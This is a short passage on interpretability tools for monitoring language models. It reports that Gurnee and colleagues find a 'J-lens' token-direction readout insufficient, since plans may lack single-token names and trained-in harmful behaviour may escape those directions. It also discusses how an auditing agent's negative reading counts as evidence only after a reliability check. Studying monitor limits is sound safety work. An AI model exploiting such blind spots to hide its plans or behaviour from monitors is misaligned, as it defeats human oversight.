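Gurnee and colleagues don't consider the J-lens sufficient for monitoring a model. A plan may have no single-token name, and a harmful behaviour that training has made automatic may not depend on the part of the activations that token directions account for.

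A concept's absence from the lens's list is stronger evidence if the lens reliably lists that concept in similar cases. If the auditing agent had first confirmed that *Russian* appears at the same position and layer when a user is openly Russian, its "no" would have been some evidence. Even then, the agent could have drawn only a narrow conclusion, because a model can use a property such as tense without the property's name ranking anywhere near the top of the list.
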